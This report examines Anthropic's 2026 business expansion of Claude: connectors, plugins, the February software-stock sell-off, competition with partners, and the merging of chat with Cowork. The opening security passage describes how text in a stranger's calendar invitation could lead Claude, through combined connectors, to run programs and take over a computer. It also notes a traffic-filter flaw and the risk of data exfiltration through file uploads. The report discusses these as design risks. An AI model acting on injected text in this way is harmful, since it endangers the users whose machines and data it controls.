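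Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, largely agreed. In his view, agents exist to link actions together, so companies should control which extensions their staff install, as they would with any powerful software. A good argument for this is that an employer knows which folders contain clients' secrets and Anthropic doesn't. But Ben Alta also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.

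Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, rejected the idea that the risk was just part of how agents work. He pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code but released desktop extensions without one. Paz said the products he tested from Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity prompted the user before going beyond the instruction. That comparison comes from LayerX, which has an interest in its own finding.

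Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, doubted that customers could fix the problem themselves. A company's IT department can restrict the environment an agent works in, but it can't add controls that the product lacks. He also had some sympathy for Anthropic, because the industry had no common security standard for agents.

Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that technically skilled people know how to isolate an agent and avoid risky connectors, but that Cowork is aimed at people who usually don't.

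Anthropic accepts much of this for Cowork. Its engineers wrote in May that office workers shouldn't have to judge technical commands and need a boundary that is always on. Yet they moved Cowork's local MCP servers outside the virtual machine. This made the servers easier to audit and let them work with other programs on the computer, but it left administrators to decide which ones were safe.

A basic weakness of leaving the choice to users is that they approve connectors one at a time, while much of the danger comes from combining them. Someone who connects a calendar in March and installs a tool that runs code in April may never think about what the two can do together. Anthropic can design Claude to recognise that combination and ask for confirmation before text from a calendar leads it to run a program. LayerX argued that passing data between connectors in this way should require the user's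 informed consent at least once.

Users also can't inspect everything they connect. They had no practical way to discover the flaw in Cowork's traffic filter, and only Anthropic could repair it. The maker of a hosted connector can change how the connector behaves after a user has approved it. Anthropic says it keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory, and advises people to test any others with fake data first.

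Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each part of an AI tool. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC said that Anthropic "does not get a pass", but that customers should expect mistakes from young software companies and prepare for them. Employers can reasonably decide whether Claude needs access to the salary files, but they shouldn't have to work out which pairs of connectors could let a stranger take over a computer by sending an invitation.

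## Selling Claude to businesses, late January to June 2026

Anthropic kept expanding what Claude could access while researchers were still testing how safely Claude could use that access. Between the end of January and mid-May 2026, the company released four packages of connectors and ready-made instructions, each for a different kind of buyer.

| Date | Release | Main contents | Intended buyer |
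|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Plugins for Cowork | 11 plugins for jobs such as sales, finance and law | Teams on any paid plan |
| 24 February | Enterprise update | Private plugin marketplaces, more connectors, plugins for HR and banking | Large companies |
| 28 April | Claude for Creative Work | Connectors to design, 3D, music and video software | Creative professionals |
| 13 May | Claude for Small Business | 15 workflows, 15 skills and links to accounting and payment services | Owners of small firms |

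### Plugins, 30 January

A plugin is an installable bundle that prepares Claude for one kind of job. Anthropic's *Personalizzare Cowork con i plugin*, the post that introduced plugins, lists four things one can contain: skills (written instructions), connectors, slash commands (typed shortcuts that start a routine) and sub-agents (helpers that Claude starts for part of a task).

Suppose a purchasing manager builds a plugin for checking supplier contracts. One skill contains the rule that the company needs at least 30 days to pay. A connector gives Claude access to the contracts in Box, and a slash command starts the check. A buyer in the department can then type the command and get a list of the clauses that break the company's rules, without knowing how to write a good prompt.

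The plugin gives Claude no more access to Box than the buyer already has, but it adds another person's instructions to the task. If the manager's skill tells Claude to send the supplier a list of objections, every buyer who uses the command may send that list under their own name, perhaps without having read the skill. Their approval settings determine whether they see the message before it goes out.

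Anthropic published 11 plugins that its own staff had built and used. Nine were for particular jobs or everyday office tasks, one searched a company's tools and documents, and one helped people make new plugins. The plugins were ordinary files that anyone could copy and change. Customers on all paid plans got them as a research preview, but Cowork saved each plugin on the user's computer, so companies could not yet share or manage them centrally.

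Other companies can make plugins too. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude* gives the example of "Salesforce in Claude", which a partner built with its own connectors and skills. A plugin can also include an MCP server that runs on the user's computer, the arrangement LayerX criticised in desktop extensions. Administrators on Enterprise plans can disable these servers.

### The fall in software shares

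On Tuesday 3 February, the second trading day after the release, investors sold shares in companies that provide legal information, business data and software.

| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database Westlaw, news | 16% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional information | 13% |
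| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

Most of these figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). The Thomson Reuters figure is from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. Reuters reported a fall of nearly 18% for Thomson Reuters, its parent company, in a story that described the shares as still "on track" for a record daily loss.

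The sell-off spread well beyond legal publishing. Shares in Docusign, Salesforce and Adobe fell between 7% and 11%, according to Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. A group of US software shares tracked by Goldman Sachs fell 6%. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, put the loss across technology shares at $285 billion in 24 hours. Over the week, software and services companies lost nearly $1 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI hype meets software reality in bloody week for stocks* (2026).

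Lenders suffered as well. Private credit funds lend to companies directly instead of through banks or the bond market. Their loans to online software firms grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026). If AI made those firms less profitable, some might not repay. Blue Owl Capital, a listed lender of this kind, fell as much as 13% during the day.

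#### What investors feared

The legal plugin could review contracts, track compliance and sort non-disclosure agreements. It consisted of instructions and connectors and, unlike a database such as Westlaw, included no case law. Anthropic told users that licensed attorneys should review everything the plugin produced.

Investors worried that Claude would reduce the number of subscriptions software companies could sell. Many software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies charge a monthly fee for each employee who uses the product. If Claude lets two people do the work of five, the customer needs two subscriptions instead of five. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders told Reuters that AI threatened "the traditional model of charging per software user" and made long-term valuations harder to defend.

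Anthropic's role as a model developer added to the worry. *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* (Easton, Ren and Reinicke) noted that start-ups such as Harvey and Legora had sold AI tools to lawyers long before the plugin appeared. But Legora and firms like it rely on models from developers such as Anthropic, which could now compete with both legal publishers and the start-ups. Three weeks earlier, the concern had been mainly about small companies. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) had suggested that Cowork could threaten dozens of start-ups.

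#### How far the plugins were to blame

The order in which shares fell supports a link to the legal plugin. Shares in legal and data services, the businesses closest to the plugin, fell first on 3 February, and the rest of the sector followed. Morgan Stanley analysts named the plugin in a note about Thomson Reuters that day. Reuters was more careful, attributing the explanation to "some investors", and in another Reuters report Indyk and Masoni called the plugin "one catalyst".

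Anthropic released the plugin on Friday 30 January, and the heaviest selling came only after a full day of trading on Monday. Kahn misdates the release to 2 February, which would put the crash within a day of it.

Software shares had also been falling since long before the Cowork plugins came out. The BIS calculates that they lost almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. A large fund of software shares dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, and 3 February was its sixth losing day in a row. Easton and colleagues mention other pressures, including a run of weak results. Only 71% of the S&P 500 software companies that had reported so far had beaten revenue forecasts, compared with 85% across the technology sector. Publicis, a French advertising group whose shares fell over 9% on 3 February, had published its results that day.

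*Markets in Focus* (2026), an analysis by the stock index provider MSCI, found that investors had marked down software companies in January and February with little distinction between them. Yet analysts' short-term forecasts for software earnings rose during February. If investors had been reacting to what the plugins could do, they would probably have treated a legal publisher very differently from a maker of security software. The plugins seem to have set off one day's selling in a market already nervous about AI.

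A stricter test would be an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news and subtracts that from how it did move:

```
abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)
```

Here α is the share's usual drift, and β measures how strongly the share tends to follow the benchmark. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to another Anthropic announcement that month, about using Claude to modernise old code. Over three trading days around 24 February, eight companies, including IBM, that maintain or modernise such code had an average abnormal return of about −6.4%.

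That result shows that investors could react sharply to news about what Claude can do, but it doesn't establish whether the plugins had the same effect. The study's benchmark is made up of seven companies, including Salesforce and Adobe, whose shares investors had sold on 3 February, so the same design could not measure how much those companies lost. Anthropic also presented its enterprise update on 24 February, with several software companies as partners. If that news lifted Salesforce and its peers, IBM and the others would look worse by comparison.

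#### What happened to the shares afterwards

An index of software shares fell 25% between Cowork's release on 12 January and 23 February, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. It then recovered slightly as Anthropic announced partnerships. TechCentral's *Software rout deepens as AI fears grip investors* (2026) reported that software shares fell steeply again on 9 April, after Anthropic's new Mythos model revived investors' fears about AI.

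Software shares recovered in the summer. In late August, Salesforce shares rose by over 20% in a day after the company reported quarterly revenue of $11.35 billion, up 11% on the year before, and a wider partnership with Anthropic. The shares were heading for their second-best day ever, according to the Swedish report *Dömdes ut som dinosaurier* (Stenlund, 2026). By early October, software shares were at their highest level of the year, and several analysts considered the fears about AI largely overstated, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 13 October that one software fund had gained 41% since April.

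A share that falls by 30% has to rise by 43% to return to its old price, so a gain of 41% would not quite make up for such a fall. Still, the gain shows that investors had changed their minds. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the episode a "misguided panic".

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found that purchased software had gained a larger share of US investment, which is hard to square with a collapse. But the underlying worry had some basis. In a survey of organisations, 32% of respondents reported skipping at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money vendors lost as a result, or whether the homemade tools worked well. It also concerns companies that write their own software, whereas an office that connects Claude to Asana still needs Asana.

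### The enterprise update, 24 February

Three weeks after the crash, several of the companies whose shares investors had sold off were supplying connectors for Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* lists LegalZoom and FactSet among the new connectors, along with Google Workspace, Docusign, WordPress and the legal start-up Harvey. The finance plugins could also use data from the London Stock Exchange Group, another company whose shares had fallen on 3 February.

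Anthropic presented the update in a livestream on 24 February (Anthropic, *The Briefing*, 2026). For a large employer, the most useful part was the private plugin marketplace, which let administrators distribute their company's own plugins to its teams and control which ones staff could use (Tarre, *Anthropic boosts Claude Cowork with new plugins, admin tools*, 2026). This filled the gap that the January release had left. It also gave the employer more influence over what Claude does in an employee's accounts, because a central team could write the standing instructions for hundreds of people.

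New plugins covered human resources, design, engineering, operations and several kinds of finance, including investment banking and private equity. In a research preview, Claude could also carry work from Excel into PowerPoint. An analyst might have it update a company valuation in a spreadsheet and then put the new figures into the slides for a client. This saves the analyst from retyping the figures, but it also removes a chance to notice a wrong number before it reaches the slides.

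Steve Hasker, the head of Thomson Reuters, appeared at the event as a customer. He thought law firms and accountants would need about 18 months to reorganise their work around tools like these. If he is right, many won't finish before the second half of 2027, however quickly Anthropic adds features.

In April, when Cowork left preview, Anthropic added spending limits for each team and a usage dashboard. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, a company can also retrieve data on each person's activity, including how often Claude used a given skill or connector. These features mainly help managers control costs and see which teams have adopted the product. They can also show where Claude is most active in the company's accounts, and so where a mistake is most likely.

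### Creative work, 28 April

Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026) introduced connectors for software that designers, musicians and 3D artists use. They differ widely in how much Claude can do:

- For Ableton's music software, Claude only answers questions from the official documentation.
- For Splice, it searches a catalogue of royalty-free sound samples.
- Adobe's connector offers more than 50 tools from programs such as Photoshop and Premiere, for working on images, video and designs.
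- In Affinity, a design program from Canva, Claude can rename layers or adjust a batch of images.
- Autodesk Fusion and SketchUp let users create 3D models by describing them.
- With Resolume, a performer can control live visuals by typing instructions.

Most mistakes here do less harm than a wrong Slack message. A designer who dislikes what Claude did to a batch of photographs can go back to the originals if someone kept them. Mistakes in Resolume are the exception, because an audience sees the result live.

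The connector for Blender, a free 3D program, shows how the open standard MCP helps Anthropic. Blender's own developers made the connector, which lets Claude find faults in a 3D scene or change many objects at once. Because it follows MCP, other companies' models can use it too. Anthropic also donated to the Blender project. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its post to explain that Blender had chosen a one-time donation rather than money through its development fund, and changed how the post described the collaborations.

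That spring, Anthropic released a package for banks and insurers with ten more plugins and an interactive app. Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman also announced a new company to provide AI services to businesses. Blackstone's shares had dropped by as much as 8% during the February sell-off.

### Claude for Small Business, 13 May

Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026) described small firms as a difficult and largely untapped market because they have few staff and little time to experiment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business* gave a similar reason for the product: small companies employ nearly half of US private-sector workers but had been slower than large ones to adopt AI, and many had never gone beyond the chat window.

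Ochman's *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* describes the package as a Cowork plugin. The owner switches it on, signs in to services such as QuickBooks for accounts, PayPal for payments and HubSpot for customer records, and then picks a job.

In the payroll routine, Claude compares the cash shown in QuickBooks with the payments on their way from PayPal. It forecasts the next 30 days, ranks the overdue invoices and prepares reminders, which the owner approves before they go out. Requiring approval at this point is sensible because a reminder to a customer who has already paid is embarrassing, while an error in a draft forecast affects nobody until someone relies on it.

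Anthropic qualifies its promise about approval. Near the top of the announcement, it tells owners that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays", but further down it says they can approve the plan first or, when they are ready, let a workflow "run end-to-end". An owner who chooses the second option may not see each reminder. The stakes are higher than in most of the January apps because the PayPal connector covers invoices, disputes and refunds.

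A small firm also lacks the safeguards that Anthropic built for large ones. The owner is often the administrator, the user and the person who answers to customers. That makes it clearer who is responsible, but there may be nobody else to check the settings or read a log. Half of the small-business owners in an Anthropic survey named data security as their biggest hesitation about AI. Anthropic responded partly with training. It produced a free online course with PayPal and planned half-day workshops in ten US cities, for 100 business leaders in each city.

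### Anthropic's strategy

Anthropic described these releases as bringing Claude to people where they already worked. It said that the creative connectors linked Claude to tools the industry "already knows and trusts", and that the small-business package put Claude "inside the tools" owners depend on. With that package, though, owners open Claude Cowork and describe the job there, and Claude uses QuickBooks or PayPal as needed.

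If enough people work this way, Claude becomes the place where work starts, and other companies' products become tools it uses. Anthropic's head of product, Scott White, came close to saying this when he told the February audience that the company was improving "how you connect every app to make Claude more effective".

Constellation Research drew a different conclusion from the same event, calling Anthropic an "ingredient brand", a supplier whose models work inside other companies' products. Thomson Reuters, for example, uses Claude in its own legal assistant, CoCounsel. Anthropic was also selling Claude directly, so a lawyer might use it through CoCounsel, or open Claude and have it fetch what it needs from a legal database. Anthropic earns money either way, but Thomson Reuters keeps the direct relationship with the lawyer only if the lawyer uses CoCounsel.

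Holger Mueller, an analyst at the same firm, thought Anthropic's real aim was to reach companies' data. He considered connecting to documents and email a good first step, but thought the key step would be connecting to "transactional data", such as records of orders and payments. The May release fits his prediction, because QuickBooks and PayPal hold such records for small firms.

MCP makes it easier for Anthropic to attract other companies as partners, because a connector they build for Claude can also work with Claude's rivals. Anthropic gets many more partners this way but gives up some control over them.

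### The partners' dilemma

Slack, Figma, Canva and Salesforce benefit immediately from a connector. A manager who would never have opened Canva may ask Claude for a poster and get a Canva design, and a customer who already pays for Slack gets more use out of it.

The longer-term danger is that people stop visiting the product itself. A company whose customers use its product every day can show them new features, learn what they struggle with and persuade them to upgrade. If a manager asks Claude for the state of a sales deal, Salesforce supplies the answer, but the conversation takes place in Anthropic's product. Fewer employees may then need their own Salesforce subscriptions, the loss investors feared in February.

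The companies' public statements stress the gains rather than the risks, as expected of endorsements for a product launch. In Anthropic's May announcement, Canva promised that a business owner could go from an idea to a published design "in one flow". HubSpot wanted its customers to have their data "wherever they work". QuickBooks said it was bringing its own AI abilities into Claude, which suggests it doesn't want to become just a place to store figures.

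Executives were a little more guarded at the February event. Hasker said it would be "fantastic" if Anthropic's model was the lead one at Thomson Reuters, but stressed that his company uses several. Seth Hain of Epic, a hospital software company, described Claude as key but said Epic was building its own "trust layer" for healthcare around it.

Figma, one of the launch partners, has particular reason for caution because Anthropic now has a product that may compete with it. In its April announcement, Anthropic promoted Claude Design, a new product for exploring ideas for software, which is close to what many people use Figma for. Claude Design could export its results to other tools, "starting with Canva", which gave Canva, another launch partner, a new source of work.

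#### Slack's rules on its data

Slack has done the most to protect its position. In May 2025, it changed the terms for its API, which other software uses to read Slack data. Outside companies may not copy messages in bulk or use the data to train language models. This hurt workplace search services, which had kept their own searchable copies of customers' messages.

Slack also slowed down commercial apps that it had not approved for its marketplace. Such an app can request a channel's history only once a minute and gets at most 15 messages each time, so reading a channel with 9,000 messages would take ten hours.

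Slack offers search on demand instead of copying. When a manager asks Claude why a showroom opening is late, Claude can query Slack and use the relevant messages in its answer, but Anthropic can't build a permanent archive from them. Claude therefore has to query Slack again for the next question, and Slack can change the terms later.

The rules give customers some protection, since fewer copies of their messages exist outside Slack. They also protect Slack's owner, Salesforce, which sells AI agents that compete with Claude. A customer might reasonably object that the messages belong to the people who wrote them, or to their employer, and that Slack shouldn't decide which AI may keep an index of them. Claude's access to a user's Slack messages therefore depends on an agreement between two companies, as well as on permission from the user and their employer.

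Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic, a customer, a supplier of connectors and plugins, and a competitor, and it seems comfortable with this mix. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, doesn't believe AI will cause software companies to collapse, according to Stenlund. The August results, which came with the wider Anthropic partnership, gave his view some support.

### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google offered

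On 5 February, OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents in large companies. Each Frontier agent can have its own identity and permissions, like an employee, whereas Claude normally acts through the account of the person who asked. A separate identity makes it obvious to colleagues when an agent has posted a message. But someone has to decide what the agent may see, and a mistake could give every employee who uses it access to files they couldn't open themselves.

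OpenAI also recruited consulting firms to help install Frontier, in a programme called Frontier Alliances. Constellation Research called this "new tech, same enterprise playbook", because business software companies have long relied on consultants to win and keep large customers.

Microsoft is both Anthropic's customer and its competitor in Copilot Cowork, which it announced on 9 March. The product uses the technology behind Claude Cowork to carry out long tasks in Outlook, Teams, Excel and other Microsoft programs. It runs in Microsoft's cloud under the permissions and security rules that a company has already set there. For an employer whose documents and email are all with Microsoft, this is simpler than granting a second company access. Microsoft pays Anthropic for the use of its models but keeps the relationship with the customer. Salesforce and Figma fear being in Anthropic's position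 when people reach them through Claude.

Google had launched its main offer, Gemini Enterprise, in October 2025. It lets employees search company data and build agents, and connects to Microsoft 365, Salesforce and Google's own office programs. Like Microsoft, Google already stores the email and files of millions of businesses, so its assistant can start with data that Claude can reach only through a connector.

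Anthropic was still at a disadvantage, as in 2025, because it owned none of the places where office workers keep their documents. Its advantage was that a company with files in Google Drive, messages in Slack and accounts in QuickBooks could use Claude across all three. That works only as long as Google, Salesforce (which owns Slack) and Intuit (which owns QuickBooks) continue to give Claude access, and Google and Salesforce sell their own AI agents.

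## From apps in a chat to whole applications inside Claude, July to December 2026

In January, people using Claude at work had to choose between asking a question in chat and handing a job to Cowork, and each interactive app showed only part of a tool. Anthropic removed both limits in the second half of 2026. It also released its own spreadsheet and whiteboard, so teams could keep some of their work in Claude.

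| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Cowork arrives on the web and on phones |
| 16 September | Cowork and chat become one product on Pro and Max plans |
| 6 October | Claude can work on files in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides (beta) |
| 23 October | The merged product reaches Enterprise plans |
| 10 November | Partners' full applications open inside Claude; Anthropic launches Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards |
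| 24 November | MCP servers can give Claude written instructions and take on longer jobs |

### Chat and Cowork become one product

At first, Cowork ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Phones can't easily run one, so Anthropic had to do the work on its own servers when it brought Cowork to phones and the web in July. Users still had to pick "Chat" or "Cowork" in the message box. Anthropic began to remove that choice for Pro and Max subscribers on 16 September. Anthropic says people on business plans see the merged version only if their organisation has turned on "Chat and Cowork unified".

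According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), every conversation now begins as a chat, and a simple question still gets a quick answer. If a task requires running code or working with files, Claude continues in the cloud and returns the finished document, analysis or slide deck.

The manager preparing the showroom might ask when the display screens will arrive and get the date in a few seconds. If the manager then asks for a spreadsheet of every supplier's delivery dates, Claude has to open the letters and build the file in the same conversation, which takes longer. The manager can close the laptop and collect the result on a phone.

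This is convenient because users no longer have to choose a mode. Harley Barnes of the data company Quantium told Anthropic that clients kept asking "which Claude should I use". But the old choice also made people think about what they were handing over. Someone who clicked "Cowork" knew that Claude would work alone for a while and might change many files. Now Claude decides whether a request like "Sort out the supplier letters" gets a short list in reply or starts an hour's work, and the user has to notice which it chose.

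Claude switches when it needs code or files, which has little to do with how risky the task is. Posting one line in Slack needs neither, so Claude can send a message to 200 colleagues from a quick chat, while a long job in the cloud may produce only a draft that nobody else sees.

The merger also makes the approval settings harder to follow, because Anthropic wrote some of its rules for Cowork alone. On business plans, "Always allow" by default lets Claude post immediately in a chat but not in Cowork. When one conversation can be either, an Owner can't tell from what the employee clicked which rule applies. Blocking an action for the whole organisation avoids the problem, since a block applies in both chat and Cowork.

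In its September announcement, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, Anthropic promised users, "You keep the final say." That is true of a report or spreadsheet, which users can correct before sharing, but it is true of a Slack message only if Claude asks before sending it.

Enterprise administrators can control access to the merged product by role and limit usage with a new "Efficient mode". They now have more reason to watch usage, because employees no longer choose when to start a long and probably more expensive job.

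### Full applications beside the chat

The January apps were small interfaces that tool makers built for the conversation. Since 10 November, tool makers can open their full applications inside Claude. *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (2026), a KIberblick article for German IT professionals, gives the examples of Notion and Atlassian's Confluence, both products for shared notes and documents. The user gets the complete editor, signed in to their own account, and Claude's changes appear there as they are made.

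| Status at launch | Companies |
|---|---|
| Named as launch partners | Asana, Canva, Carta (company share records), Dropbox, monday.com, Smartsheet (spreadsheet-style project plans), Vercel and Webflow (both for building websites) |
| Given as further examples | Adobe, Atlassian, Box, HubSpot, Notion |
| Still preparing their versions | Figma, Harvey, Shopify |

Claude can, for instance, use Adobe's tools to retouch photographs or black out passages in a PDF. Four of the January partners, Amplitude, Clay, Hex and Slack, are missing from the list, though their smaller interfaces still work in the conversation.

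The upgrade is a public preview that Anthropic is gradually releasing to all plans, including the free one. It requires the merged version of Claude, on the web or in the desktop app. On phones, people can still use interactive connectors within a conversation, but they can't open the side panel or a full site, or pin an app to Claude's menu.

On a computer, a user can pin Asana to the sidebar and open it without prompting Claude. They can move tasks by hand and type a request only when they want help. An employee who works this way may rarely visit Asana's own website, which software companies have reason to fear.

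#### Why the January version left websites out

The designers of MCP Apps had left out external websites because the pages would have been hard for the model to see and for the host to review.

Anthropic addresses the first problem by having Claude work through functions that the tool's developer supplies, and says Claude "can only take actions the connector's developer has made available". If Asana offers a function for changing a deadline but none for deleting a project, Claude can change the deadline but can't delete the project, even when the page shows a delete button. This is narrower and more predictable than letting Claude click around a website, as it does in a browser.

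Anthropic addresses the second problem by choosing which developers to trust. KIberblick reports that only connectors with a "Verified" listing in Anthropic's directory can embed a website or appear in Claude's menu, which excludes community-made connectors. This keeps out unknown developers, but it can't replace a review of the page, because a verified company may still change its live site several times a day.

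The help page on interactive connectors has another gap. Anthropic describes the sandbox and the ban on purchases there in terms of "in-chat views" and doesn't say that either covers full sites, so an employer shouldn't assume that the ban applies to, say, an upgrade button on a partner's website.

KIberblick also complained that Anthropic's pages didn't explain what information about the conversation an embedded app receives or how long anyone stores the data it displays. The MCP Apps standard partly addresses the first point. The sandbox keeps an embedded page from reading the conversation, but the host passes it the details of each tool call. If Claude puts a sentence from a confidential letter into an Asana task, Asana receives that sentence.

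#### Watching Claude work

Suppose the manager has the project plan open in Asana and asks Claude to delay everything after the screens' arrival by two weeks. The manager can see each deadline change, and will probably notice if Claude moves the opening party but not the caterers. A text summary such as "11 tasks updated" would make that mistake much harder to catch.

When Claude changes a date in a shared Asana plan, the new date is already in Asana by the time it appears on the manager's screen, and colleagues may get a notification before the manager has finished reading. Watching Claude work there only helps the user correct mistakes quickly. When Claude is editing an unpublished Canva poster, watching is nearly as good as approving changes in advance, because the user can undo a change before anyone else sees it.

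Users who have chosen "Always allow" for such edits get no prompt, so they can supervise the edits only by watching Claude work. Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise the agent partly by watching, but they have chosen to do so. The merged product encourages people to close their laptops while Claude works, and people who do that won't see the dates change.

### The same permissions, more functions

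The upgrade is on by default wherever the connector is on. Organisations that had allowed all of a connector's tools get the new functions automatically as they arrive, which KIberblick considers the most important point for administrators in Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic's assurance that interactive connectors use "the same permissions you granted when connecting the tool" is accurate as far as the account is concerned.

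Claude's abilities also depend on which functions the connector offers. Suppose an Owner allowed everything in a project tool's connector in the spring, when Claude could only read tasks and add comments. The sign-in already included permission to edit, but no function used it. In November the developer adds a function that rewrites the schedule. Claude can now change dates, even though Anthropic has added no permission and the Owner has made no new decision. An Owner who had selected functions one by one would presumably have to allow the new one first.

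According to KIberblick, when an Owner connects an app for the whole organisation and Claude issues the connection, all roles get access unless the Owner changes that. A new employee might find an app connected, displayed and ready for Claude to edit on their first morning, and may not have to make a choice until the approval prompt appears.

What an Owner should switch off depends on what they want to prevent.

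| Aim | What to switch off | What Claude can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep other companies' pages out of Claude | The tool calls that display them | Read and edit through the text functions |
| Stop Claude from changing anything in a service | Its write actions | Search and read |
| Stop all use of the connector | The connector | Possibly reach the service through a browser |

An Owner could easily choose the first option when they mean the second. An Owner worried about wrong messages should let Claude read Slack but not post there, an example Anthropic gives. Individual users can also turn off particular functions from a menu in the conversation.

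KIberblick suggests scrutinizing Claude's write access as closely as that of a new colleague on probation. The comparison is helpful for an initial review, but a connector, unlike most new colleagues, can gain functions overnight when a supplier releases an update. Owners would need to repeat the review each time this happens.

### Claude Sheets and Whiteboards

Anthropic launched its own office tools on the same day. They are types of "artifact", Anthropic's name for something Claude makes that a user would show to other people, such as a document or a dashboard.

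In Claude Sheets, a team and Claude edit the same spreadsheet, which can have formulas and several tabs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Workplace Features To Take On Microsoft and Google* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Claude can change cells directly while explaining its edits. Claude Whiteboards is a shared board for arranging ideas. According to Simons's *Claude now has its own workplace tools* (2026), a user can talk through a plan and have Claude lay it out for the team to edit.

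Anthropic renamed its existing dashboard product Claude Data. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026), it can take figures from services such as Snowflake and Salesforce and use definitions that a company's data team has certified. This helps when the sales and finance departments count revenue differently. Each chart shows its query and when it was last refreshed, so readers can check where a number came from.

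Claude Meetings followed in beta on 12 November for Team and Enterprise plans. Claude joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant, takes notes, answers questions and can build a whiteboard while people talk. It can also look things up in connected apps, so an answer that draws on one participant's files reaches everyone on the call, including people without access to those files.

#### Competing with partners and investors

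*Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, noted that Claude Sheets closely resembles Excel and Google Sheets. Microsoft and Google have both invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools* (Forlini, 2026) described the launch as part of Anthropic's effort to change white-collar jobs beyond coding.

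Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had released an add-on and connectors for Google's office programs. Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026) describes how people can use Claude inside their Google files or work on those files from Claude. A company can therefore keep its budget in Google Sheets and have Claude edit it there, or move it to Claude Sheets.

Several connector partners are in a similar position.

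| Anthropic's tool | Partner with a similar product |
|---|---|
| Claude Sheets | Smartsheet |
| Claude Whiteboards | Figma, with FigJam |
| Claude Data | Amplitude and Hex |
| Claude Docs | Notion and Atlassian, with Confluence |
| Claude Slides and Claude Design | Canva |

Claude's apps only partly overlap with partners' products. A quick budget in Claude Sheets won't replace a Smartsheet plan that 300 people use every day, with its own rules and history. The risk for partners is greater with new work, because someone who starts a plan in a conversation with Claude can now finish it there and may never open the partner's product. Anthropic promotes this advantage, pointing out that a user can take an idea from whiteboard to spreadsheet to dashboard without repeating the details.

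Other AI companies were doing the same. OpenAI had released tools a few weeks earlier for making presentations and visualising company data, and Meta's agent, Muse, could build small apps for particular tasks. Anthropic's new tools make it less dependent on other companies' office programs if customers keep their documents in Claude.

#### When an artifact uses a work account

A spreadsheet in Claude affects nobody else until someone shares it, but artifacts can also connect to the user's other accounts. A project board Claude made could read tasks from Asana and write changes back.

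Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* describes a different approval process for artifacts that use connected apps. The first time an artifact needs a connected app, Claude shows the user which functions the artifact will use and asks for approval. That choice then applies whenever the user opens the artifact. Artifacts can't use functions that need approval for each action.

The rule lets Owners reliably stop artifacts from posting in Slack by requiring approval for every message. It also means that artifacts don't ask for approval each time they act. An employee whose board can't update Asana may be tempted to loosen the approval setting.

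People can share artifacts, and each person connects their own accounts. Suppose a project manager shares a board with a button that marks Asana tasks as finished. A colleague who clicks the button changes Asana under their own name, using code that Claude wrote for the project manager. The list of functions shown at first use is the colleague's main chance to find out what the button can do. An organisation's owners can turn off these connections for everyone in it.

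### What MCP servers could do from 24 November

Two weeks later, Anthropic extended what the makers of connectors can supply. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes four additions:

- **Skills over MCP** lets a server provide written instructions along with its functions. Claude loads them when a job calls for them.
- **Tasks** lets a server work on a long request and return the result later.
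- **Elicitation** lets a server ask the user for missing information in the middle of a job.
- **File Uploads** lets Claude send a file to a connected app.

Carta, the share-records company, is preparing a use of Claude that could involve all four. Claude would draft and issue share or option grants from a document the user uploads. Carta's skill might give Claude instructions for drafting the grant. Its server could request a date missing from the document, then process the grant while the user does something else. If Claude misread 1,000 shares as 10,000, correcting the grant could require a lawyer, so a person should check the number before Carta issues anything.

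Skills save users from writing good instructions themselves. Shopify's skills help Claude build a merchant's online shop from start to finish, and HubSpot's help new customers get set up. But a server's skills update whenever its developer changes them, without the user installing anything. If an employee connected a service in October, Claude could be following instructions in December that neither the employee nor the employer has read. With a plugin from the company's own marketplace, an administrator at least decides when staff get a new version.

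File transfers have a more obvious risk, because they could give an attacker another way to get data out. On business plans, Anthropic keeps the feature off until an Owner turns it on.

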